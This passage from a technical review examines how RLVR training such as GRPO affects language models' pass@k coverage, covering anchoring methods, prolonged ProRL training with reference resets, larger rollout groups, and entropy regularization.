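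Zhou's two-mode model gives a simplified description of the loss. For each problem, the base model follows a correct type of solution with probability $w$ and an incorrect type with probability $1-w$. If $w$ is at or above some threshold, training commits the language model entirely to the correct type, which raises pass@k on that problem by $(1-w)^k$. Otherwise, training commits it entirely to the incorrect type, which lowers pass@k by $1-(1-w)^k$. At $k = 256$, a problem with $w = 0.3$ gains practically nothing, because the base model was already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts, while a problem with $w = 0.01$ loses 0.92. Zhou assumes this commitment and does not derive it from GRPO. Zhou notes that exact KL-regularized training would raise the success rate on every problem the base model can solve at all, and attributes the loss to the small number of rollouts in each group.

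Zhou tested the idea with a modified form of GRPO, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA):

1. Sample eight answers to each training problem from the frozen base model, and repeat this every 100 steps.
2. If at least one is correct, train on the problem with GRPO as usual.
3. If none is correct, apply only a KL penalty that holds the model's answers to that problem close to the base model's.

The rule protected about 70% of the training problems and needed only 1% more rollouts. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000 updates on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The base model had a pass@1 of 10.2 and a pass@256 of 69.1. Averaged over three runs each, GRPO scored 25.1 and 68.3, and PBA scored 29.0 and 73.0.

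Single runs with other settings tested simpler explanations. The last column shows the change in pass@256 on boundary problems relative to the base model, in percentage points:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| KL penalty on all problems | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Entropy bonus on all problems | 22.9 | 70.8 | −13 |
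| Protection of a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Removal of the problems PBA would protect | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| PBA | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

The entropy bonus prevented two thirds of the loss on boundary problems but lowered pass@1 by about two points. Removing the protected problems from training improved both scores over GRPO, so part of PBA's benefit came from not training on them, and the KL penalty added the rest. The last 700 updates of the GRPO run left pass@1 unchanged and lowered pass@256 by 1.8 points. Each control had only one run at one setting, so a better-tuned entropy bonus might have done better.

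PBA's pass@256 was about four points above the base model's, but this gain could have come from making rare successes more frequent rather than from finding new kinds of solution. On out-of-reach problems, both PBA and GRPO produced almost no correct answers.

Some of the paper's figures should be read with caution. It reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems in a set of 3,000, while PBA lost 91. But another table, of diagnostic results, lists only 201 losses for GRPO across all categories, so the two counts cannot describe the same set of problems. The GRPO averages of 25.1 and 68.3 are also identical to those Yue and colleagues reported for step 150 of their run with the same base model, although Zhou's runs lasted 1,000 updates.

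The two-mode model also leaves out links between problems, which matter here because the 3,000 problems were held out from training. The language model never drew a rollout group for any of them, so missing signal can have affected them only indirectly, through similar training problems and the shared weights.

### Equal base success, different outcomes

Yang's statistical audit of crossovers found that problems with the same base success rate often fare differently after training, contrary to what a fixed threshold implies. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL-1.5B solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. It solved the first problem 53 times in one half of the attempts and 52 times in the other, so the difference was not a sampling accident. Tests on all 20 sets of results, including programming problems and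 two base models from outside the Qwen family, rejected the idea that the base success rate alone determines the rate after training.

Such divergence lowers pass@k even when average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training moves one to 1.99% and the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 is still 1%, but average pass@256 falls from 0.92 to 0.51, because the first problem's pass@256 rises only to 0.99 while the second's falls to 0.03.

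Yang attributes the divergence to how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. For example, a base model might answer each of two problems correctly 10% of the time, but always give the same wrong answer on the first and spread its errors evenly over 90 wrong answers on the second. If training sharpened the distribution by squaring each answer's probability and rescaling, the success rate would fall to about 1% on the first problem and rise to about 53% on the second. A reward for correct answers would raise both rates, but the first would stay much lower.

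The models' answers fit this explanation. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B each lost 33 competition problems, about 3% of the set. In the other comparisons where the curves crossed, the share was typically about 2%. Yang calls the lost problems "locked". More than 99% of the answers to them ended normally with a stated result, and a check of 4,224 answers found no correct one that the checker had missed. With a 32,000-token limit, a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the attempts on locked problems, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common error.

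Some problems may appear locked only by chance. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, DeepScaleR never solved 59% and ProRL never solved 44%. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 on each problem would miss 37% by chance. Further sampling gives stronger evidence that some problems are locked. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, ProRL still had not solved 13 of its 22 locked problems after 4,352 attempts each.

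Yang gave ProRL the start of a correct solution by the base model for each of nine persistently locked problems, but this rarely helped. ProRL never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% with 4,096. On one geometry problem, the model identified the overlapping regions that the correct answer depends on, then expressed doubt and returned to the simpler wrong answer, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

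### Controlled runs up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their data, training length and algorithm, so Yang also trained several models from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four GRPO runs of 100 updates used the same 8,000 problems with different group sizes and KL penalties. A fifth model received supervised fine-tuning on written reference solutions, which existed for 1,405 of those problems. The test covered 3,000 new problems. All models answered each one 256 times, then gave 4,096 fresh answers to each of the 700 hardest. The differences from the base model at $k = 4{,}096$ are in percentage points:

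| Training | First k below the base model | Difference at k = 4,096 | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker KL penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

All four GRPO models fell behind their base model near $k = 200$ and stayed behind. The losses were small, between 10 and 17 problems out of 3,000. Only the run with groups of 8 met the standard for a supported crossover, and at $k = 4{,}096$ all four bands include zero. The runs agree, which is suggestive, but they share a base model, training problems and test problems.

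Quadrupling the group size did not visibly reduce the loss of solvable problems, which suggests that missing signal is not the main cause. This evidence is weak, because a group of 16 attempts still has an 85% chance of missing a solution that the model finds in 1% of attempts.

GRPO also narrowed the range of answers much more than fine-tuning did. In 256 attempts at a problem, the base model gave 18.2 different final answers on average, the fine-tuned model 8.6 and the GRPO models 4.0 to 4.4. Fine-tuning used solutions from outside the model, as distillation does, so its lead over GRPO does not show that GRPO could have kept its coverage without them.

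### Liu's theorem: when a gain must cost something

Liu argues that the loss is unavoidable: any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The proof rests on three premises:

- **Fixed strategies.** The model has a set of solution strategies that it uses across problems, and strategy $j$ solves problem $x$ with a probability that training does not change.
- **Reweighting.** Training changes only how often the model picks each strategy. It multiplies strategy $j$'s share by $e^{\tau f_j}$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1, where $f_j$ is the strategy's average success over all problems and $\tau$ is the amount of training.
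- **Exclusive specialization.** For every strategy, there are some problems that no other strategy can solve.

The strategies' shares always add up to 1, so if one rises, another must fall. The model then becomes less likely to solve the problems that only the shrinking strategy can solve.

Suppose that strategy A always solves problems 1 to 3 and never problem 4, while strategy B solves only problem 4. The base model picks each half the time. A succeeds on 75% of the problems and B on 25%, so training favours A, and at $\tau \approx 9.2$ the mix has moved from 50/50 to 99/1:

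| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, 50/50 | Trained model, 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.757 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Training raises pass@1 by almost half but cuts the model's chance of solving problem 4 to 1% per attempt. The base model's pass rate overtakes the trained model's at three attempts per problem.

A loss on one problem does not always lead to a crossover. To derive a crossover, Liu needs a fourth premise, "fine coverage", that the base model's hardest problems are solvable only through strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Training takes probability away from those strategies, so it makes the hardest problems even harder, and these problems determine pass@k at large $k$. In simulations with this premise, the curves crossed in all 400 cases. For simulations without it, the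 paper's main text reports no crossovers in 400 cases, but its appendix gives a rate of 15%.

The paper also describes cases in which training can raise average success without lowering it on any problem. If one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, moving probability to it harms none of them. Moving probability to a strong generalist can also harm none of them, even when each strategy is the best on some problem. In Liu's example, two specialists each solve their own problem with certainty, and a third strategy solves those two problems 96% of the time and a third problem with certainty. Each specialist does worse outside its own problem, so moving probability from both to the generalist raises average success by 17 points without lowering it on any problem.

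These exceptions make the theorem much narrower than its paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price". Liu checked the theory on simulated strategies and on published curves, including Zhou's, but didn't train a language model. PBA beat the base model at all five values of $k$ that Zhou measured, up to 256. Liu expects the base model to overtake PBA at some larger $k$, but nobody has tested this.

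### Does training only reweight fixed strategies?

Liu's conclusion that RLVR cannot widen coverage depends on the premise that training never improves a strategy or creates a new one. Evidence from public models suggests that this premise is often nearly true. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026, not the Yang of the crossover study) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models trained from them. He looked for problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, success on these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1 on any of four test sets. He also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of those wins held up when he sampled again or read the reasoning. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, but this strengthens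 the result, because such a lenient test should have overstated the gains.

Controlled experiments show that training can change how often a model completes a strategy once it has started, a rate that Liu's theory assumes is fixed. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The experiment gave the model the opening of a particular type of solution and measured how often the model completed it. On the same problems and type of solution, the completion rate rose from 1.2% at training step 25 to 9.3% at step 200.

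Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed a small model forming new strategies. They trained it from scratch on an artificial language in which fixed rules replace strings of letters with single letters, so they knew everything it had learned and could check every step it wrote. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it only for reaching the right final letter. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed.

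The model learned to combine rules into single steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it can turn "bae" directly into "a". It reused these combined steps on later problems and, with 16 attempts, reliably solved problems that the base model rarely or never solved in 1,024. The base model had solved none at the two hardest levels. A model fine-tuned only on successful answers improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in those answers. Qwen3-4B showed a similar gain when trained with GRPO to simplify logical circuits. The gain in the artificial language depends on the token limit, since the harder problems required shorter solutions but no new rules.

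The model's prior knowledge also affects the outcome. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills when the model had first learned the component skills, and the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had instead memorized examples of the combined task, it caught up with the trained model within 32 attempts, as would be expected if training had only reweighted existing strategies.

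## Training for much longer with reference resets

If a model can form new combinations of skills during training, a longer run should give it more chances to do so. But long runs tend to stall, because the model settles on a few ways of answering and the KL penalty holds it near its starting point. *Scaling Up RL*, published by NVIDIA researchers in July 2025, describes a recipe meant to keep a small model improving for thousands of steps. It is part of the same group's work on prolonged reinforcement learning, which they call ProRL.

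### The recipe

The starting model was the distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The training set held about 136,000 problems in five domains:

| Domain | Problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Right or wrong |
| Programming | 24,000 | Share of tests passed |
| Science | 25,000 | Right or wrong |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Partial credit possible |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | Partial credit possible |

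At each step the model wrote 16 answers of up to about 8,000 tokens to each of 256 problems. The algorithm was GRPO with four adjustments:

- **High sampling temperature.** A temperature of 1.2 made unlikely tokens more frequent in the rollouts.
- **Uneven clipping.** The lower bound was 0.2 and the upper bound 0.4. A token with a probability of 1% could therefore rise to about 1.4% before clipping stopped the push, instead of 1.2% with equal bounds of 0.2.
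- **Dynamic sampling.** The team discarded problems on which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, since these give no gradient.
- **A very weak KL penalty.** The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.0001.

The clipping and the filter came from DAPO, an openly published variant of GRPO. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks, and consisted of eight successive runs:

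| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, without the instruction-following data | Validation scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that did not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
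| 6–7 | 32 rollouts per problem, two resets | Scores and answer length rose |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, 16 rollouts again | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

### What a reset changes

The team monitored the KL divergence, entropy, answer length and validation scores, and reset when the validation scores fell sharply or stopped rising rather than on a fixed schedule. The validation set included AIME 2024 and other benchmarks that the team also used for its final results, so the final scores on those benchmarks may be slightly too high.

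A reset replaces the reference policy and clears the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which help determine the size and direction of each update. It does not change the model's weights.

The effect on the penalty is easiest to see in an idealized case. If training ran until it reached the best possible policy for a given reference, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

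where $r$ is the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Take $\beta = 1$ and a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time. With a fixed reference, the success rate can rise to 2.7% and no further. If the reference then moves to the new model and training continues, the odds grow by the same factor again. After five such rounds the success rate is 60%, and after ten it is above 99%. The penalty still limits how far the model moves between resets, but it no longer limits the total distance from the original base model.

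This account does not fully explain why NVIDIA's run needed resets. With $\beta = 0.0001$, a model whose success rate rose from 1% to 100%, with no other changes, would incur a penalty of less than 0.0005, compared with a reward of 1. The penalty can only have mattered if the model also drifted in ways that did not improve accuracy, which is plausible for answers thousands of tokens long. The team did observe that the KL term could come to dominate the training loss and shrink the updates.

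Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason for moving the reference. They construct a single-problem example in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. Simple policy-gradient training first raises the average reward while pushing the probability of the best answer almost to zero, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve has a noticeable effect only after that probability has already fallen.

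Their remedy combines a strong penalty with a reference that moves to the latest model after every round. If each round ends close enough to its own optimum, the model keeps at least half of the base model's chance of giving a best answer on most problems throughout training. Huang and colleagues name ProRL and the training procedures of DeepSeek's models as similar methods used in practice.

The resemblance is loose, since ProRL combined a tiny penalty with a handful of resets rather than a strong penalty with constant ones. The collapse in the example also requires partial credit. On a single problem with rewards of only 1 and 0, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one cannot rise while the other falls. The example could therefore apply to ProRL's programming and puzzle data, but not directly to its mathematics data. The theorem's guarantee for "most problems"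 is also modest, covering about 79% of them with 100 rounds. It concerns answers that the base model can already produce, so it could explain how resets prevent losses but not how they would add new solutions.

### Gains on a single attempt

*Scaling Up RL* reports that NVIDIA's trained model scored higher than its base model by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 on science questions and 18.1 on following instructions. Another passage in the paper gives slightly different figures, including 15.7 for mathematics. The mathematics, programming and science scores are pass@1, estimated from 16 answers per problem. The puzzle and instruction scores are average rewards over 16 answers, and part of the puzzle gain came from learning the expected answer format.

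None of these figures measures coverage. The claim that prolonged training widens coverage comes from the group's first ProRL paper (May 2025). Wu and colleagues cite that paper for the view that base models match RLVR-trained models only in domains where the base models were already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially expand reasoning in others. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from NVIDIA, credits the ProRL paper with showing that prolonged training can expand the "reasoning boundaries" of language models.

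### Coverage of the released models

Wu and colleagues tested two released versions of ProRL on 3,404 problems. Four of the researchers had also worked on *Scaling Up RL*, so the test came partly from the group that developed the recipe. Both versions and their base model had up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each of the others. The table also gives the counts for four larger models and their base models. For the 14B models, Wu and colleagues allowed half as many attempts and left out one programming benchmark.

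| Trained model | Solved by its base model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | 2,563 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5B) | 2,563 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,771 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,771 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,441 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,497 | 16 | 23 |

ProRL v2 gained 48 problems and lost 175, and its coverage fell from 75% of the problems to 72%. Chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 15 problems, far less than the net loss of 127. The losses were more lopsided in mathematics, with 9 problems gained and 62 lost, compared with 39 gained and 113 lost elsewhere.

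ProRL v1 and v2 each solved 2,436 problems. The further training that turned v1 into v2 added as many losses as gains.

On short factual questions, v1 lost 26 problems and gained 3. Another language model judged the answers, and lucky guesses and checking errors may have inflated the losses. But they are a poor explanation for the losses in programming, where v1 lost 37 problems and gained 16 across three benchmarks.

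Wu and colleagues also measured the probability that ProRL and its base model assigned to reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among at each token, so higher perplexity means less probable text. On the AIME 2024 problems that ProRL no longer solved, the perplexity of Sonnet's reasoning rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL. On those that neither model solved, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91. It fell on the olympiad problems that ProRL newly solved. Prolonged training therefore made these particular solutions to the unsolved problems less probable, though it could have made other, untested solutions more probable.

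Yang's test on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, found a smaller loss at far fewer attempts. Differences from the base model are in percentage points:

| Trained model | k = 1 | k = 128 | Range for the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No supported loss |
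| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No supported loss |

The first two models share a base model, so comparing them is a rough test of longer training. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepScaleR trained for 1,750 steps, while ProRL v1 trained for 2,450 and used twice as many problems per step and at least twice as many rollouts per problem. ProRL trained on at least five times as many answers in total. It gained almost four points more than DeepScaleR on the first attempt and lost about as much as DeepScaleR did at 128 attempts. Longer training did not remove this loss or make it noticeably worse here. The recipes also differ in their data and settings, so the comparison cannot show what the resets contributed.

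The 7B models show that long RLVR training need not reduce coverage at 128 attempts. Their developers used recipes other than ProRL, and the Skywork team was among those who had argued for dropping the KL penalty, which would leave no reference to reset. Size may matter as much as the recipe. The 7B models started from a stronger distilled model, and the test included no 7B model trained with ProRL.

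Finding no loss at 128 attempts also does not rule out loss at larger budgets. In the test by Wu and colleagues, which gave each model 8,192 attempts, Skywork-OR1-7B lost 31 problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and gained none relative to its base model. At 128 attempts on Yang's problem set, which drew partly on the same benchmark, Skywork matched its base model. The base model may have kept finding rare solutions after Skywork stopped finding them, although the checker is also more likely to accept a wrong answer over so many attempts.

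Longer training alone can make a model lose more of the problems its starting model solved. Wu and colleagues tracked a 300-step DAPO run that began from the same 1.5B model as ProRL, giving each checkpoint 256 attempts per problem. On OlympiadBench, the step-30 checkpoint solved 13 problems that the starting model did not, but failed 22 that the starting model solved. By step 300, those numbers were 5 and 61, and pass@256 had dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%. On Minerva, pass@256 was 62.5% for the starting model, 62.9% at step 120 and 58.5% at the end. A coverage gain measured partway through a run may therefore not last.

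### More rollouts after the plateau

By 3,000 steps, ProRL v2 had nearly stopped improving. In BroRL, Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the theorem) continued from that checkpoint in two ways. One run kept 16 rollouts per problem, and the other used 512. The scores are pass@1 for mathematics and programming and the average score for puzzles:

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
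|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The run with 512 rollouts kept improving, but only slightly. After 174 hours, it had gained 1.3 points on mathematics and about 2 on the other two sets. After about 140 hours of each kind of training, its advantage was 0.33 percentage points in a paired comparison over more than 10,000 problems, enough problems to make even that difference clearly larger than chance would produce.

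More rollouts give rare solutions a better chance of appearing in a group. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{16} \approx 1.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-0.001)^{512} \approx 40\%$$

With 16 rollouts each time, the model would have to attempt the problem about 63 times on average during training to produce a success, compared with two or three times with 512 rollouts.

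If the success rate stays constant, however, the larger group does not find more successes for the same amount of sampling. Thirty-two visits with 16 rollouts each also produce 512 answers and have the same 40% chance of including a success. But the model changes between visits, and updates on other problems can make the rare solution even rarer before it turns up. A large group avoids this because all 512 answers come from the same version of the model.

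Large groups also changed which problems passed the filter, and the share of samples that gave a usable signal rose from 41% to 62%. Some of that increase must come from easy problems. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 85% of groups, but all 512 are correct in only 0.6%. The higher share therefore doesn't show how much more the model learned from hard problems. Part of the advantage over time also came from the GPUs, which generated nearly twice as many answers per second when they worked on large groups.

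Liu and colleagues support the method with a simplified model of a single update, in which the model chooses among options that are either correct or wrong. The total probability of the correct options, $Q$, changes by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{N}\Bigl[(R_c - S)(1-Q)A + (S-R_w)\,Q\,B + S\bigl(Q\,U_w - (1-Q)\,U_c\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $R_c$ and $R_w$ the rewards for correct and wrong options. $A$ and $B$ are the sums of squared probabilities over the correct and wrong options the model sampled, and $U_c$ and $U_w$ are the same sums over the options it did not sample. $S$ is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled options.

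The first two terms in the brackets are never negative, because raising the probability of sampled correct options and lowering that of sampled wrong ones both help. The third term can do harm because, if $S$ is positive, the update pushes down every option the model did not sample, including correct ones. An option with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the unsampled sums on average, so the term shrinks as $N$ grows. For an option with probability 1%, going from 16 to 512 rollouts reduces this contribution by a factor of nearly 150. In a simulation with 128,000 options, correct options stopped losing probability once $N$ was large enough.

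This model covers a single problem and gives each option its own adjustable score. It leaves out the shared weights through which progress on one problem can harm another, so it does not show that large groups prevent that harm. Liu and colleagues also did not measure coverage on their real models. In Yang's controlled runs, described earlier, raising the group size from 4 to 16 had no visible benefit for coverage, and BroRL did not test sizes between 16 and 512. Its 512-rollout run also used fewer problems per step and a higher learning rate than its 16-rollout run, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the number of rollouts.

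### Which ingredients have been tested separately

*Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, varied several parts of its recipe one at a time. A sampling temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable and lowered both the reward and the AIME 2024 score, while a temperature of 1.2 started lower but overtook it. The higher temperature also did better late in training. An upper clipping bound of 0.4 gave the best validation scores, and the filter sped up improvement. A small KL penalty and uneven clipping each slowed the fall in entropy compared with plain GRPO. These tests support the settings as ways to keep training stable and raise scores, but none measured pass@k at large $k$.

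The same report gives much less evidence for resets. When the team extended Run 1 without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Run 2 used the same settings but began with a reset, and its scores continued to improve. This is only one pair of runs, and the reset both changed the reference and cleared the optimizer's memory, so either could have caused the difference. Later resets often coincided with new data, new penalties or more rollouts.

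Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, tested resets more directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and judge their own answers, with and without periodic updates of the reference. The runs with updates reached higher rewards. Pan and colleagues explain this with a bound that holds for any reward $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r}]$$

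Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and the reward is 1 or 0. The last term is then about 0.16, so if the divergence stops growing at 0.3, the success rate cannot exceed 46%. A reset returns the divergence to zero and makes the better model the reference in the last term, which leaves room for further progress. The bound does not explain why the divergence stops growing, and it no longer restricts anything once the divergence is large. The experiment measured rewards that mixed correct solutions with correct self-judgments, so it shows that resets can help training continue but does not show that they widen coverage.

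Resets might have no effect beyond weakening the penalty. In the idealized case above, training for $n$ rounds with resets produces the same policy as training with a fixed reference and the penalty divided by $n$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with gradually weakening the penalty, using a reward model trained on human preferences. Weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, but resets worked better still. The proposed explanation is that resets keep the policy near answers that the reward model judges reliably. That explanation is less relevant to RLVR, where a program checks the result.

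Resets are not necessary for a long, stable run. He and colleagues trained the same distilled 1.5B model for 4,380 steps with 8 rollouts per problem, fixed settings, no KL penalty and no resets. Their only special measure was a raised upper clipping bound. Their model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL v2, and used about half as many training tokens by their estimate. The comparison somewhat favours their model, because it trained only on mathematics while ProRL trained on five domains. The comparison also covers only single-attempt accuracy. He and colleagues did not test their recipe with resets, which might still have improved it.

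None of these studies continued two runs from the same checkpoint, one with resets and one without, and compared them problem by problem at large $k$. Researchers would need that comparison to find out whether resets affect coverage.

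## Keeping outputs varied through entropy regularization

Researchers use entropy regularization to stop a model from settling too early on a few ways of answering. Several methods reliably keep the model's next-token probabilities spread out during training. Most papers compare these methods only with other training methods, so it is harder to establish whether they also let a model solve more problems than its base model.

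### Token entropy and how it collapses

At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$. The entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Suppose that only four tokens are possible:

| Probabilities | Entropy $H$ | $e^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

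The last column gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. A model's token entropy is the average of $H$ over all positions in its answers. It is usually well below 1, because most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict.

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in token entropy to nearly zero. When Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the model's entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.02 (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*).

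Entropy falls mainly because the model is rewarded for correct answers. When an update raises the probability of a sampled token, the probabilities of the other tokens must fall. The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewards mostly make likely tokens likelier, while penalties mostly shift probability from them to other tokens. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

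A formula makes this more precise. For a small update in a simplified form of policy-gradient training,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \, \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(v), A(v)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(v)$ is the advantage of token $v$, and the covariance is taken over the model's own probabilities. Take two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An advantage of 1 for the likely token and 0 for the other lowers entropy by about $0.2\eta$. Swapping the advantages raises it by the same amount. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that a covariance approximation of this kind correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, leaving out a run that had failed.

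### The law linking reward to entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues proposed an empirical law in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (May 2025), which Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) restate in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is the model's performance, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, performance is 0.43 at an entropy of 1 and 0.54 at 0.5. Its maximum is $b - a = 0.60$, at an entropy of zero. On this account, a model improves by reducing its entropy and stops improving when none is left.

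The law does not hold for every kind of training. It predicts that performance will stay at its starting level if entropy does, but when Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of a run whose entropy had collapsed. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms, and the ranking by accuracy did not match the ranking by entropy at either size. One algorithm brought entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its 7B model reached 71.0% on MATH500. Each setting had only one run, but a single counterexample is enough to show that low entropy does not always mean poor accuracy.

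Entropy is also only loosely correlated with pass@k. Across their training runs, Jin and colleagues found rank correlations between entropy and pass@64 of 0.13 to 0.59 on five mathematics benchmarks, and negative correlations on one programming and one instruction-following benchmark.

### Entropy bonuses and target levels

The simplest remedy adds average token entropy to the training objective:

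$$J = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \alpha H$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to choose. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two values. At 0.001, the bonus had little effect, and entropy fell early in training. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. The model's probabilities for the first token had become almost uniform over the vocabulary, and its answers were mostly meaningless tokens.

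The size of the vocabulary helps explain the explosion. If a model splits its probability equally between two sensible tokens, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If it gives 90% to one sensible token and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100,000 irrelevant ones, the entropy is about 1.48. The bonus is therefore more than twice as large for noise as for a real choice. Each meaningless token also makes the next one harder to predict, so the output becomes more disordered as the answer continues.

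Entropy can also explode late in training, as it did when Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a plain entropy bonus in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*. They used very few problems from the target subjects, a setting in which collapse is more severe than usual. A run that looks stable after a few dozen steps may still fail. Warning signs include a steep rise in entropy, high entropy at nearly every position rather than at a few, and incoherent text.

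An adaptive coefficient avoids having to fix $\alpha$ in advance. The developers of Skywork-OR1 proposed a version that works towards a target entropy $\delta$:

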